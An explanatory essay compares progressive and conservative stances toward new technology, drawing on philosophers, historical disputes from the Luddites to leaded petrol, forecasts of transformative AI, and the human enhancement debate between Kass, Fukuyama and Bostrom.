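# Progressives and conservatives about technology, and why the division returns in debates over transformative AI

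## What do "progressive" and "conservative" mean when the subject is technology?

Disputes over powerful new technologies tend to divide people into progressives and conservatives. Progressives presume that major technological change is good and expect anyone who wants to restrain it to justify the restraint, while conservatives presume in favour of existing arrangements and expect justification from anyone who wants to change them. Both words come from politics, but neither names a party here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the legal reformer Jeremy Bentham as a "Progressive" and the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge as a "Conservative" in an 1838 essay.

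Human enhancement is one of two technologies that have drawn much of the recent argument. It means using technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range, rather than to cure disease. For example, a drug that restores a failing memory is a treatment, but one that gives a healthy student a better memory than anyone has ever had is an enhancement. Transhumanists hold that humans may and should overcome their biological limits in this way, while bioconservatives would ban or tightly restrict enhancement.

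Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Superintelligence is a higher standard, met only by AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

### Three claims under one label

"Progressive about technology" can mean holding any of three views. The first is that major technological change is usually good. The second is that the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict a technology, not on those who would build it. The third is that such change should come quickly. "Conservative" covers the three opposite views.

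People understandably conflate the political and technological meanings of these words. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott did so in his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative*, in a passage that *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (2009) reproduces. He argued that innovation brings certain loss and only possible gain, because it always disturbs more than the innovator intended. The "onus of proof" therefore rests with the innovator, and a slow pace is better than a rapid one, with pauses to look at the results. The American investor Marc Andreessen takes the opposite view in a 2023 manifesto, which The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* examines. He calls technology the "spearhead of progress", treats people who want limits as enemies, and argues that society has to accelerate.

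However, a person can accept one of the three claims without accepting the others. Imagine Ruth, who spends a long career deciding which new devices a hospital will use. As a young manager, she believes that most new devices improve care. She still requires each manufacturer to prove in a trial that its device improves care, because the good record of devices in general is little evidence about a particular one. She also introduces each device ward by ward so that the nurses can learn to use it. At this stage, she accepts the claim about value but neither of the others.

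Ten years later she thinks the typical new device is no better than the old one. But she has come to believe that surgeons are entitled to choose their own tools, so anyone who wants to forbid a device must show that it does harm. She only urges surgeons to take their time. At this point she accepts only the claim about the burden of proof. Near retirement she is as doubtful as ever about new devices and again demands trials, but she now accepts the claim about pace. Once a device passes, she wants it in every ward within the month, because running two systems side by side causes mistakes.

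Moving from "technology is usually good" to "people who want to restrain it must justify doing so" requires another premise, about how much harm the failures do. Suppose that nine devices in ten each save one life and the tenth kills twenty people. A bet that any given device is good will win nine times in ten, yet the ten together kill eleven more people than they save. Two well-known rules, the precautionary principle and its rival the proactionary principle, try to settle which side should bear the burden of proof.

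### Why this is not left against right

In everyday speech "conservative" means right-wing, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition that distrusts grand plans of every kind, including plans to free all markets, and that is hard to reconcile with the radicalism of Margaret Thatcher. Oakeshott thought a person could consistently be conservative about government and "radical in respect of almost every other activity", as Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024) notes.

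Opinion on nuclear power shows how poorly the political and technological divisions match. The Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured building more plants, in a survey of 5,085 American adults. That 17-point gap is much smaller than the party gaps on coal mining (50 points) and offshore drilling (52). It is also smaller than the 30-point gap between men (74% in favour) and women (44%), and men and women differ within both parties.

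A later poll, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), asked which energy sources the country should emphasise more. Nuclear power again divided the parties least, with 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanting more emphasis on it. For wind power the figures were 22% and 81%. The right therefore can't be described simply as conservative or progressive about technology, since Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to nuclear power and much less favourable to wind.

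ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports complete agreement, with 84% of each party calling nuclear power alongside wind and solar important for affordable electricity. That result deserves less weight. ecoAmerica is an advocacy group, and its question bundles reactors with two other sources and a promise of cheap power. Party does matter more when the reactor is close to home: Gallup found that 59% of Republicans would favour a plant in their own area and 59% of Democrats would oppose one.

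In an older case, Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. The plant's later opponents ranged from family-minded traditionalists worried about their heritage to utopian leftists, with critical engineers in between. After the opponents narrowly won a referendum in 1978, parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity.

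The conservative position also depends on what already exists. The columnist John Stossel recalls in *Nuclear Power* (2026) that Andrew Cuomo, a Democratic governor of New York, won applause for closing a nuclear plant "14 years ahead of schedule". The plant already existed, so closing it was the change, and a strict conservative about technology would have put the burden of proof on Cuomo. His successor, Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, supports nuclear plants in the state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025).

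### Three reasons to be conservative about technology

The oldest reason is that inherited arrangements contain knowledge that nobody can fully state. Edmund Burke, the statesman whose 1790 attack on the French Revolution became the starting point for later conservatives, thought that each person's "private stock of reason" was small and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Over generations, people drop the practices that fail and keep the ones that work, often without recording why. A reformer who rebuilds from a written plan therefore loses the knowledge that nobody wrote down.

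Oakeshott paired this with a theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) describes his distinction between technical knowledge, which a beginner can learn from rules, and traditional knowledge, which comes only from practice. In Ruth's hospital, the dosage chart is technical knowledge, while an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse is traditional knowledge.

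Uncertainty alone does not favour caution, since the unforeseen effects of a change might be good. In *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value* (2016), Kieron O'Hara recognises this difficulty and adds a second premise, that people typically undervalue the society they have, so any change risks destroying something useful that they had overlooked. From both premises, O'Hara concludes that the innovator carries the burden of proof, and that change should come in small steps, "reversible where possible", with a rigorous evaluation before each new step.

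Another theorist, Martin Beckstein, objects that a conservative of this sort would turn radical as soon as the uncertainty ended. O'Hara answers that in social matters it never ends. His answer is more convincing about what a technology does to a society than about whether the technology works, because engineers can test a valve until it breaks but nobody can test a labour market that way. O'Hara also accepts that much depends on the starting point. A conservative in Syria in 2016 might have welcomed upheaval because so little was left to spoil.

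Attachment is a separate reason, and it does not depend on uncertainty. A person may know that a replacement would be better by every measure and still want to keep the old thing. Oakeshott wrote, in lines excerpted in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, that the conservative esteems the present for its familiarity: "Stay with me because I am attached to you." His example, quoted in *The Great Eternal Now* (2013), was the Masai, who, when they were moved to a reserve in Kenya, gave its hills and rivers the names of the ones they had left.

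The philosopher G. A. Cohen later defended a version of this view, and Bushnell observes in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative* (2022) that recent philosophy of conservatism has focused on the value people find in what exists. The view's weakness is that it mainly represents people who have something to enjoy. Oakeshott conceded that the conservative disposition will be weak or absent where the present is "arid". Abolishing slavery destroyed arrangements to which slave-owners were deeply attached, and few people now think their attachment should have counted for much.

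Someone with no fondness for the past can still care about irreversible loss. A society that puts off a good change can usually adopt it later, losing only the benefits it would have had in the meantime, but it cannot recover something it has permanently destroyed. So even when gain and loss look equally likely and equally large, there is a reason to keep the choice open. This reasoning does not support blocking changes that people can easily undo. It can also be a reason against delay, because delay causes an irreversible loss when a patient dies before a cure arrives.

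### Three reasons to be progressive about technology

The simplest progressive argument is that technology makes people better off. Andreessen gives the example of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the mid-twentieth century, which inventors produced because people were starving. Proponents of this argument measure success by incomes, energy prices and the cost of living. Later gains build on earlier ones, so a delay today also harms people who are not yet born. Because the argument depends on results, it fails for any technology that does more harm than good.

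Freedom to experiment is a different ideal, and it does not depend on each experiment turning out well. Postrel (1998), in *The Future & Its Enemies*, calls it "dynamism": an open-ended society in which people try things under predictable rules and nobody decides the outcome in advance. Postrel calls the opposite "stasis", a society that changes only with permission from a central authority. According to *FORWARD TO THE FUTURE*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, stasis has two kinds of supporters: reactionaries, who want the past back, and technocrats, who want to impose a design on the future. A planner who loves new technology but wants to choose all of it would therefore count among Postrel's opponents. So would Pat Buchanan on the right and Ralph Nader on the left, whom Postrel finds on the same side in opposing international trade.

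Postrel and Burke start from much the same premise, that no single mind knows enough to design a society. Burke concludes that people should rely on what earlier generations worked out, while Postrel concludes that as many people as possible should be free to try something new. Their disagreement is largely about how far a mistake spreads. If a failed experiment ruins one firm, others can learn from it with little harm to themselves, but if it damages everyone at once, there may be nobody left who is able to learn from it.

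Democratic techno-progressivism, which the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes developed in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), gives government a much larger role. Its supporters hold that technology can free people from want, illness and dependence if accountable public authorities regulate it and ensure that its costs, risks and benefits are fairly shared. They do not count more scientific knowledge as progress until that sharing happens. Many also defend people's right to modify their own bodies and minds, or to refuse to. Hughes and Andreessen could both welcome a life-extending drug but disagree about who should pay for it and who should approve it.

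### What counts as progress

Some of these quarrels stem from a disagreement about what "progress" means. In a 1980s lecture discussed in The New Atlantis, the German philosopher Robert Spaemann distinguished two meanings of the word. Builders make progress on a house when each step brings it nearer to completion. If the roofers never come and the house stays uninhabitable, putting up the walls was not progress. A pianist practising a Beethoven sonata makes progress even if she never masters the piece, because playing is worth doing in itself and she is getting better at it. The magazine calls the first kind of progress extrinsic and the second intrinsic. Whether the pianist is maturing as a musician is a matter of judgement, unlike whether the house is getting nearer to completion, which is a question of fact.

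Andreessen mostly talks about problems solved, as a builder would. The British writer Paul Kingsnorth, who declares himself "against progress", wants thick communities and work that means something to the people doing it. So when one side says that industrial farming ended famines and the other replies that it turned the care of land into a factory job, both may be right, and better figures on crop yields will not settle their disagreement. Enhancement raises the same difficulty more sharply. A pill that gave a beginner the skill of a concert pianist would be a great success for anyone who wanted to hear the sonata played, but would defeat the purpose for someone who valued the practising.

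The New Atlantis argues that both sides are confused. Andreessen never says what building is for, and seems to value it for its own sake. Kingsnorth knows what kind of life he wants but leaves the tools to people he distrusts. Both men treat progress as a single quantity for the whole of civilisation and disagree only about whether to increase or reduce it.

They are extreme cases, though, and the distinction fits some of the six positions better than others. It largely explains why people who appeal to attachment and people who appeal to rising incomes so often fail to address each other's arguments. It explains much less about a dispute between Postrel and O'Hara, who could agree on every goal and still disagree about who has to prove what before anyone begins.

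## How did earlier disputes over new technologies turn out?

Progressives often answer warnings about a new technology by saying that people have given such warnings for two centuries while life kept improving. Conservatives point to warnings that people later regretted ignoring. Five disputes, ranging from knitting frames in Nottinghamshire to lead in petrol, help test both arguments.

### The Luddites

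The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, "General Ned Ludd". The word now means someone who hates technology, which History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* considers a mistake. Clothworkers had lived with new machines since the thirteenth-century water mill and showed no special hostility to those that left them no worse off. Nottinghamshire's knitters protested against wage cuts. Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced frames that could do the job without them, and Lancashire's handloom weavers feared the power loom.

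In a letter of February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate blamed the trouble on pay. In many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work, some hosiers had taken the chance to cut pay, and the frame-breakers mostly attacked those hosiers' knitting frames. When a frame-breaker took some cloth at Clifton, somebody returned it the next day. But there were exceptions, such as at Lenton, where a gang smashed five frames whose knitters certified that they had no complaint about their pay.

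The progressive side also made its case in print. A Manchester handbill of March 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", told spinners and weavers that machinery had quadrupled their numbers. It compared the rioters to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge across the Thames, and asked "what right have those few to complain?" when everyone else gained. Parliament responded to the riots with the Frame Breaking Act of 1812, which made machine-breaking punishable by death, as History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* recounts. At York in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

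The handloom weavers fared about as badly as they had feared. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put their weekly wage at 240 old pence in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while the wages of cotton factory workers stayed at around 120. After adjusting for prices, the weavers lost more than half their income. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

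The power loom explains only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Rates for handwoven cloth had been dropping since 1800, yet in 1813 Britain still had only 2,400 power looms, against 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade. In 1808 the weavers of Royton, near Manchester, blamed the war with France for their distress. But the number of power looms then rose to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, and the hand trade never recovered.

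The gains came late for workers in general. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Other economists dispute the account of the earlier period. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) finds from newer data that labour's share of national income changed little. *Fact of the Week* (2020), from ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, draws on the same research to argue that wages rose slowly because productivity did, with wages up 12% and productivity up 16% between 1770 and 1820. Economists therefore disagree about whether employers kept the gains or there were few gains to share. On either account, wages rose by roughly an eighth in fifty or sixty years, which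 is longer than most people's working lives.

### Haldane and Russell

A century later the argument was about biology. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to a Cambridge society called the Heretics, which soon became a short, popular book. *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924) presents part of his forecast as an essay written 150 years later by a rather stupid undergraduate. In this imagined history, doctors abolish infectious disease and a laboratory-made alga doubles the yield of wheat. Two scientists produce the first child grown outside the womb in 1951, and by the undergraduate's day fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman". Only a few men and women, selected for their qualities, become parents, so each generation writes better music and commits fewer thefts.

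Haldane did allow for accidents. In his story, the alga escapes into the sea in 1942, and the surface of the tropical Atlantic turns to jelly for two months. Even this ends well, because fish multiply until England can feed itself.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied the following year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). He largely accepted Haldane's biology but had much less trust in the people who would control it. He feared that science would serve "the power of dominant groups". He expected governments to win the right to sterilise people they judged unfit, and in time to treat opposition as proof of imbecility. Officials might also inject the children of rulers with a disposition to command and the children of workers with a disposition to obey. Russell thought that science threatened to destroy civilisation and that the only solid hope was a world government, which one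 group would probably have to impose by force.

Haldane and Russell both got a good deal wrong. Haldane expected windmills and stored hydrogen to power England in about four hundred years, and he doubted that nuclear power would ever be commercially viable. Britain opened a commercial-scale nuclear station in 1956, and wind power arrived centuries earlier than he expected. He also predicted that children would be grown outside the womb, which has not happened. Russell predicted obedience injections and a world government, and neither has appeared.

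Russell, however, was soon proved right about sterilisation. Some American states already had sterilisation laws when he wrote, and went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany passed its own law in 1933 and sterilised about 400,000. Haldane had imagined selective breeding as a prize for the gifted, but what governments adopted was closer to what Russell had described. This is some evidence for Russell's general point that a discovery does good or harm depending on the purposes of whoever controls it. Rubin, in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, connects the exchange to the question of whether new powers call for a new ethic or for closer adherence to principles that people already profess.

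Russell also joked about two-sided disputes, writing that if room temperature were a political question, one party would demand absolute zero, the other would demand the melting point of iron, and both would abuse anyone who wanted something in between.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation, or IVF, is a smaller version of Haldane's idea that did come true. Doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and then place the embryo in a woman's womb. Progress Educational Trust's *JBS Haldane and the Birth of IVF* makes a case for dating the idea of IVF to his lecture. Robert Edwards and Barry Bavister fertilised human eggs in a laboratory in 1968, and Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born in 1978. No child has yet been gestated entirely outside the body, and Science News' *What 20th century science fiction got right and wrong about the future* remarks that Haldane's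 details became murky at that stage.

In the early 1970s the physician Leon Kass, later a leading bioconservative in the enhancement debate, and the theologian Paul Ramsey argued that IVF was an unethical experiment because it might harm the child, who could not consent to the risk. Other critics worried about its effect on the family or objected that doctors would discard embryos.

The fear that IVF would harm many of the children born through it proved wrong. More than 500,000 babies a year are now born through IVF and related treatments, and most are healthy. Premature birth and low birth weight are somewhat more common among them, partly because clinics often transferred several embryos at once.

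The objection to discarding embryos is a moral claim rather than a prediction, so the number of healthy children born through IVF has no bearing on whether it is correct. The Catholic Church still holds it. Most people stopped being shocked, as Haldane had predicted. He thought a biological invention begins as a "perversion" and ends as a ritual, and he gave the milking of cows as an example. But people can get used to harmful things as easily as to harmless ones, so the fading of disgust is poor evidence that the disgust was mistaken.

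### The pause on recombinant DNA

At about the same time, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that most worried the signers, such as giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance.

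The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some work also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

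Researchers then tested the danger. In one set of experiments they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing their rules at the end of the decade. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and no epidemic from recombinant DNA has followed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was groundless. Berg's defenders could answer that nobody knew this in 1974, and that finding out in an orderly way was worth a delay of only seven months.

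### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, which could give more power from less fuel. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey.

The US Surgeon General called a conference the following May. Frank Howard, speaking for the company that sold the lead additive, said industry could not abandon an apparent "gift of God" because of a mere fear. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use nearly everywhere before anyone noticed. The company had suspended sales, and a government committee examined drivers and garage workers for several months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban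 but urged further study. Sales resumed in 1926.

Henderson was right about both the poisoning and the delay. The committee had looked for obvious illness over a few months, which was a poor way to detect a slow harm to children. For forty years, most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry. By the time better evidence arrived, refineries and car makers had come to depend on the additive. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what is wrong with it. When American refiners began to remove the lead in the 1970s, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third in four years. Researchers have since linked childhood exposure to lower intelligence. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

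### The track-record argument

The progressive reply to warnings about AI often relies on history in the following way:

1. People have often warned that a new technology would do great harm.
2. Most of those warnings were false.
3. The warning about AI is like them in the respects that matter.

It is reasonable to infer from false warnings about earlier technologies that the warning about AI is probably false too. An insurer who knows only a driver's age reasons the same way, pricing the policy from the record of other drivers of that age, and usually does well.

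Spinners rioted in 1779, but cheap machine-made yarn created so much work for weavers that the displaced spinners soon found jobs. Many economists of the early nineteenth century inferred that machinery would be just as painless in other trades. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, assured Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main book, probably, as Acemoglu and Johnson suggest, because he had seen what happened to the weavers. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) stresses that the same trade gained from one invention and was harmed by the next. The economists' inference failed because, when factories mechanised weaving too, no other trade was growing fast enough to take the weavers in.

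The five disputes don't give the second premise much support either. Henderson's warning was true. The weavers' fears were true for themselves but not for their grandchildren. Russell was right about sterilisation but wrong about much else. The medical fears about IVF were mostly false, and those about recombinant DNA were false as far as anyone can tell. But five famous cases can't show how often such warnings are true, and there is no complete list of past warnings that would let us calculate it.

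Selective memory makes this worse. People repeat absurd warnings because they make good stories. When a warning comes true, as with asbestos, people tend to remember the case as one of pollution or public health and forget that it began as an argument about a new technology. Conservatives select their examples too, since anyone who wants to frighten an audience can list lead, asbestos and thalidomide. Progressives can reply with averages instead of anecdotes, because incomes and lifespans have risen enormously even with all the failures included. Haldane observed that no slum in the Britain of his day had an infant death rate even a third as high as that of a medieval royal family. This is good evidence that technology as a whole has benefited people, but it doesn't show how often warnings about particular technologies were true, which is what the second premise is about.

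Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst never happened, but it would clearly be a mistake to call the warning a false alarm. Progressives can fairly object that this defence could excuse any failed prediction, since whoever made it could claim that the warning prevented the disaster. We can address that objection by looking for evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on the outcome. There was plenty for chlorofluorocarbons, since scientists measured the ozone loss over Antarctica. Researchers had little such evidence for recombinant DNA, and nothing terrible followed when the authorities relaxed the rules and many more laboratories took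 up the work.

Long-run averages can hide the ruin of a whole generation, as happened to the weavers. A weaver who was thirty in 1806 got nothing from the wage growth that began when he was in his sixties. History Today argues that the Luddites' failure is still no cause for regret, because the new machines released workers for other industries and brought cheaper cloth to ordinary buyers. Delay would also have hurt workers. Real wages grew by about 1.3% a year between 1840 and 1900. If stopping the machines had pushed that growth back by a decade, workers from 1850 to 1900 would have earned about an eighth less than they did.

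Both points show that it would have been wrong to stop the machines, but not that the weavers had to bear the losses. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law banned workers from bargaining together. The country was growing richer and could have compensated the weavers while keeping the looms, so their case is better evidence for sharing the gains from technology than for halting it.

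Extinction is a particular problem for learning from past technologies, because nobody would be left to look back on one that killed everyone. If each of ten past technologies had carried a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity, people would have survived all ten in only about 35 of every 100 such worlds. Historians in each of those 35 worlds would find no extinctions, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless. On this view, survivors can't judge how lucky they have been from the absence of past extinctions.

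There are two good replies. The first is that survival is more likely in a safe world. Someone who began by thinking the safe and risky worlds equally probable, and then counted survival as evidence, would put the chance of being in the safe one at about 74%. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad makes this reasoning attractive. A prisoner whom every marksman misses could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about whether survivors may reason this way, but the second reply avoids that dispute. If technologies often came close to killing everybody, some should have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and survivors would have noticed. None has, which is reassuring about technologies whose failures vary in severity. It is much less reassuring about a technology that might do little harm until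 it did a great deal, as people who fear superintelligence expect.

### Technologies that people gave up

Caution also causes harms that are never recorded. Patients injured by a wrongly approved drug can be identified and can sue, but when nobody develops a drug, the people it would have saved die of a disease that everyone regards as natural. If critics had stopped IVF in 1971, no one could now identify the children who would have been born through it. Progressives can therefore fairly argue that even a complete history of technological disasters would leave out the harm done by too much caution.

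AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* excludes decisions made out of self-interest, such as a company dropping a product that might bankrupt it, because they reveal little about whether ethical concern can outweigh a strong incentive.

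Societies have sometimes left particular technologies alone for decades. Possible examples include geoengineering, the genetic engineering of humans, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These cases count against Haldane's 1923 claim that scientific research was in little danger while capitalism and rivalry between nations lasted, because both would always create demand for its results. His claim may still be true of research in general.

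Cases in which people held back from a technology are good evidence that restraint is possible, but each needs its own argument about whether the restraint was worth it. Challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines sooner in 2020, and a progressive could call forgoing them the worst of many needless losses. A conservative could cite the long reluctance to edit human embryos as a success.

### Is AI like the technologies in the record?

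The third premise of the track-record argument depends on which past technologies AI resembles. There are hundreds of precedents if AI is one more useful machine, but only two, farming and industry, if it will change society as much as they did. Neither of those changes went smoothly for the people who lived through it.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why people disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the disagreement. "Transformationalists" expect the transformation, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Among transformationalists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil regards the transformation as certain, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom regards it only as likely. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether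 intelligence can exist without biology, how far into the past and future it is sensible to look, and whether technological growth will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis look at much the same data but disagree about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. But he thinks a faster technology replaces each one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and will flatten. It is hardly possible to tell from early figures who is right, because growth on the standard S-curve slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. A process that is a tenth of the way up still grows at 90% of its original rate and looks almost exactly like one with no ceiling.

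Fisher and Severini similarly argue that, across the whole economy, new ideas push technology forward while bottlenecks hold it back, and the future depends on which grows faster. They conclude that the transformationalists have more to prove, since they need a favourable answer to all three questions. They also warn that belief in an inevitable transformation can help bring it about, because companies and states that expect it will race to be first.

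Their first question seems less important than they make it. A machine that did most of society's work could transform society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent, so a transformationalist can leave that question open. They also go too far in treating the answers as beyond scientific proof, as one of their own examples suggests. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States the figure has since reached about 92%. Nobody could have refuted the forecast when he made it, but within two decades ordinary statistics had shown it was wrong.

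## What did the two sides argue about human enhancement?

In February 1997, scientists near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Over the next decade, philosophers argued about whether people should copy, redesign or improve human beings, and they made the case for each side more precisely than anyone had in the disputes over looms and petrol.

Transhumanists chose their own name. According to Suuronen's history *What is Bioconservatism?* (2024), the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in a 1957 essay to describe the belief that the human species can "transcend itself" as a whole. Suuronen complains that Julian never explained what transcendence would consist of, or what would count as progress towards it. Julian's brother Aldous had written *Brave New World*, the novel that opponents of enhancement cite most often.

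The other side mostly got its name, "bioconservatives", from its transhumanist opponents. An early example is James Hughes's essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. Few of the people given the name adopted it. Jürgen Habermas, the leading left-wing philosopher of postwar Germany, did so in 2011, when he said that nobody could call him politically conservative but that he would "happily" accept "bioconservative". "Luddite" was a ruder alternative. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, Carrico (2004) thought it unfair even to people he disagreed with, because most of them welcomed other technologies and relied on modern medicine.

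Bostrom (2005) writes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that transhumanists would normally let parents choose enhancements for themselves and their future children, while bioconservatives want their proposed bans to apply worldwide. He admits that this division is crude, and some of the best-known bioconservative arguments don't support a ban.

### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, who had opposed IVF in the 1970s, chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics from 2001 to 2005. His best-known argument is about cloning, but people have applied it to enhancement ever since. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, reasons roughly as follows:

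1. People of all kinds recoil from the idea of cloning a human being.
2. In crucial cases, revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words.
3. Widespread revulsion is therefore evidence that something is wrong, and anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition has to make the case.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. His best example of revulsion worth trusting is incest between a father and a consenting daughter. Most of us are surer that this is wrong than of any explanation why, and someone who objected only to the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point.

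The British philosopher John Harris mocked this reliance on disgust as "olfactory moral philosophy", as if one could sniff out wrongdoing. His complaint is serious, because many people were once as confidently disgusted by marriage between black and white people as they are by incest. We therefore need some other way to tell wise disgust from prejudice. Kass also lists rape and murder among the acts whose horror no argument can match, but it is easy to say why those are wrong, since somebody suffers or dies.

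Kass also argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity and that choosing a child's genes in advance would turn procreation into manufacture. These arguments deserve an answer, but disgust adds little to them, and it is more useful as a prompt to look for reasons than as a substitute for them.

Kass's broader fear about enhancement was that people who mastered their own nature would end up as pacified as the characters in *Brave New World*. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Kass predicts that "Promethean man will become a contented cow". Bostrom answers that the novel depicts the opposite of enhancement, because its rulers deliberately stunt most people's minds. He also denies that naturalness is any guide to what is good, since cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too.

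### Fukuyama on human nature and equal rights

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous ideas, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. The argument of Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, has three steps:

1. Equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence.
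2. Enhancement would change that essence, and would change it in some people but not in others.
3. Enhancement therefore threatens the belief on which equal rights rest.

Fukuyama points out that when Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, women and black people were not included. It took generations of struggle to establish that being human is enough to entitle someone to equal rights. He asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind, especially in countries too poor to buy the technology.

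Bostrom replies that some people can gain moral status without others losing it. Western societies have extended it to men without property, to women and to people who aren't white, and could extend it again. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, because people would probably modify themselves in many different ways and to different degrees. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent it. Bostrom makes an exception for any being powerful enough to take over the planet, such as a superintelligent machine. Its creator would have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not launching it.

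The American philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that anyone who can reason about how to act has full moral status, and that being cleverer doesn't bring more of it. A Nobel laureate has no stronger right to life than a bus driver, so someone far cleverer than any laureate wouldn't have one either.

These replies show that enhanced and unenhanced people would deserve equal rights, but Fukuyama is partly worried about whether they would get them. Slave-owners justified slavery by inventing natural differences between races, and a real difference in ability would give people who wanted to deny others equal rights a better excuse. Bostrom's history of growing inclusion is somewhat reassuring, but the groups in it gained their rights partly by showing that the supposed differences were false.

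They also disagreed about dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as a right to basic respect from dignity as a kind of excellence, and holds that posthumans (people enhanced far beyond present limits) could have both. He later drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai to describe dignity as excellence. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he left out many passages in which Kolnai warned against the sort of world Bostrom hoped for.

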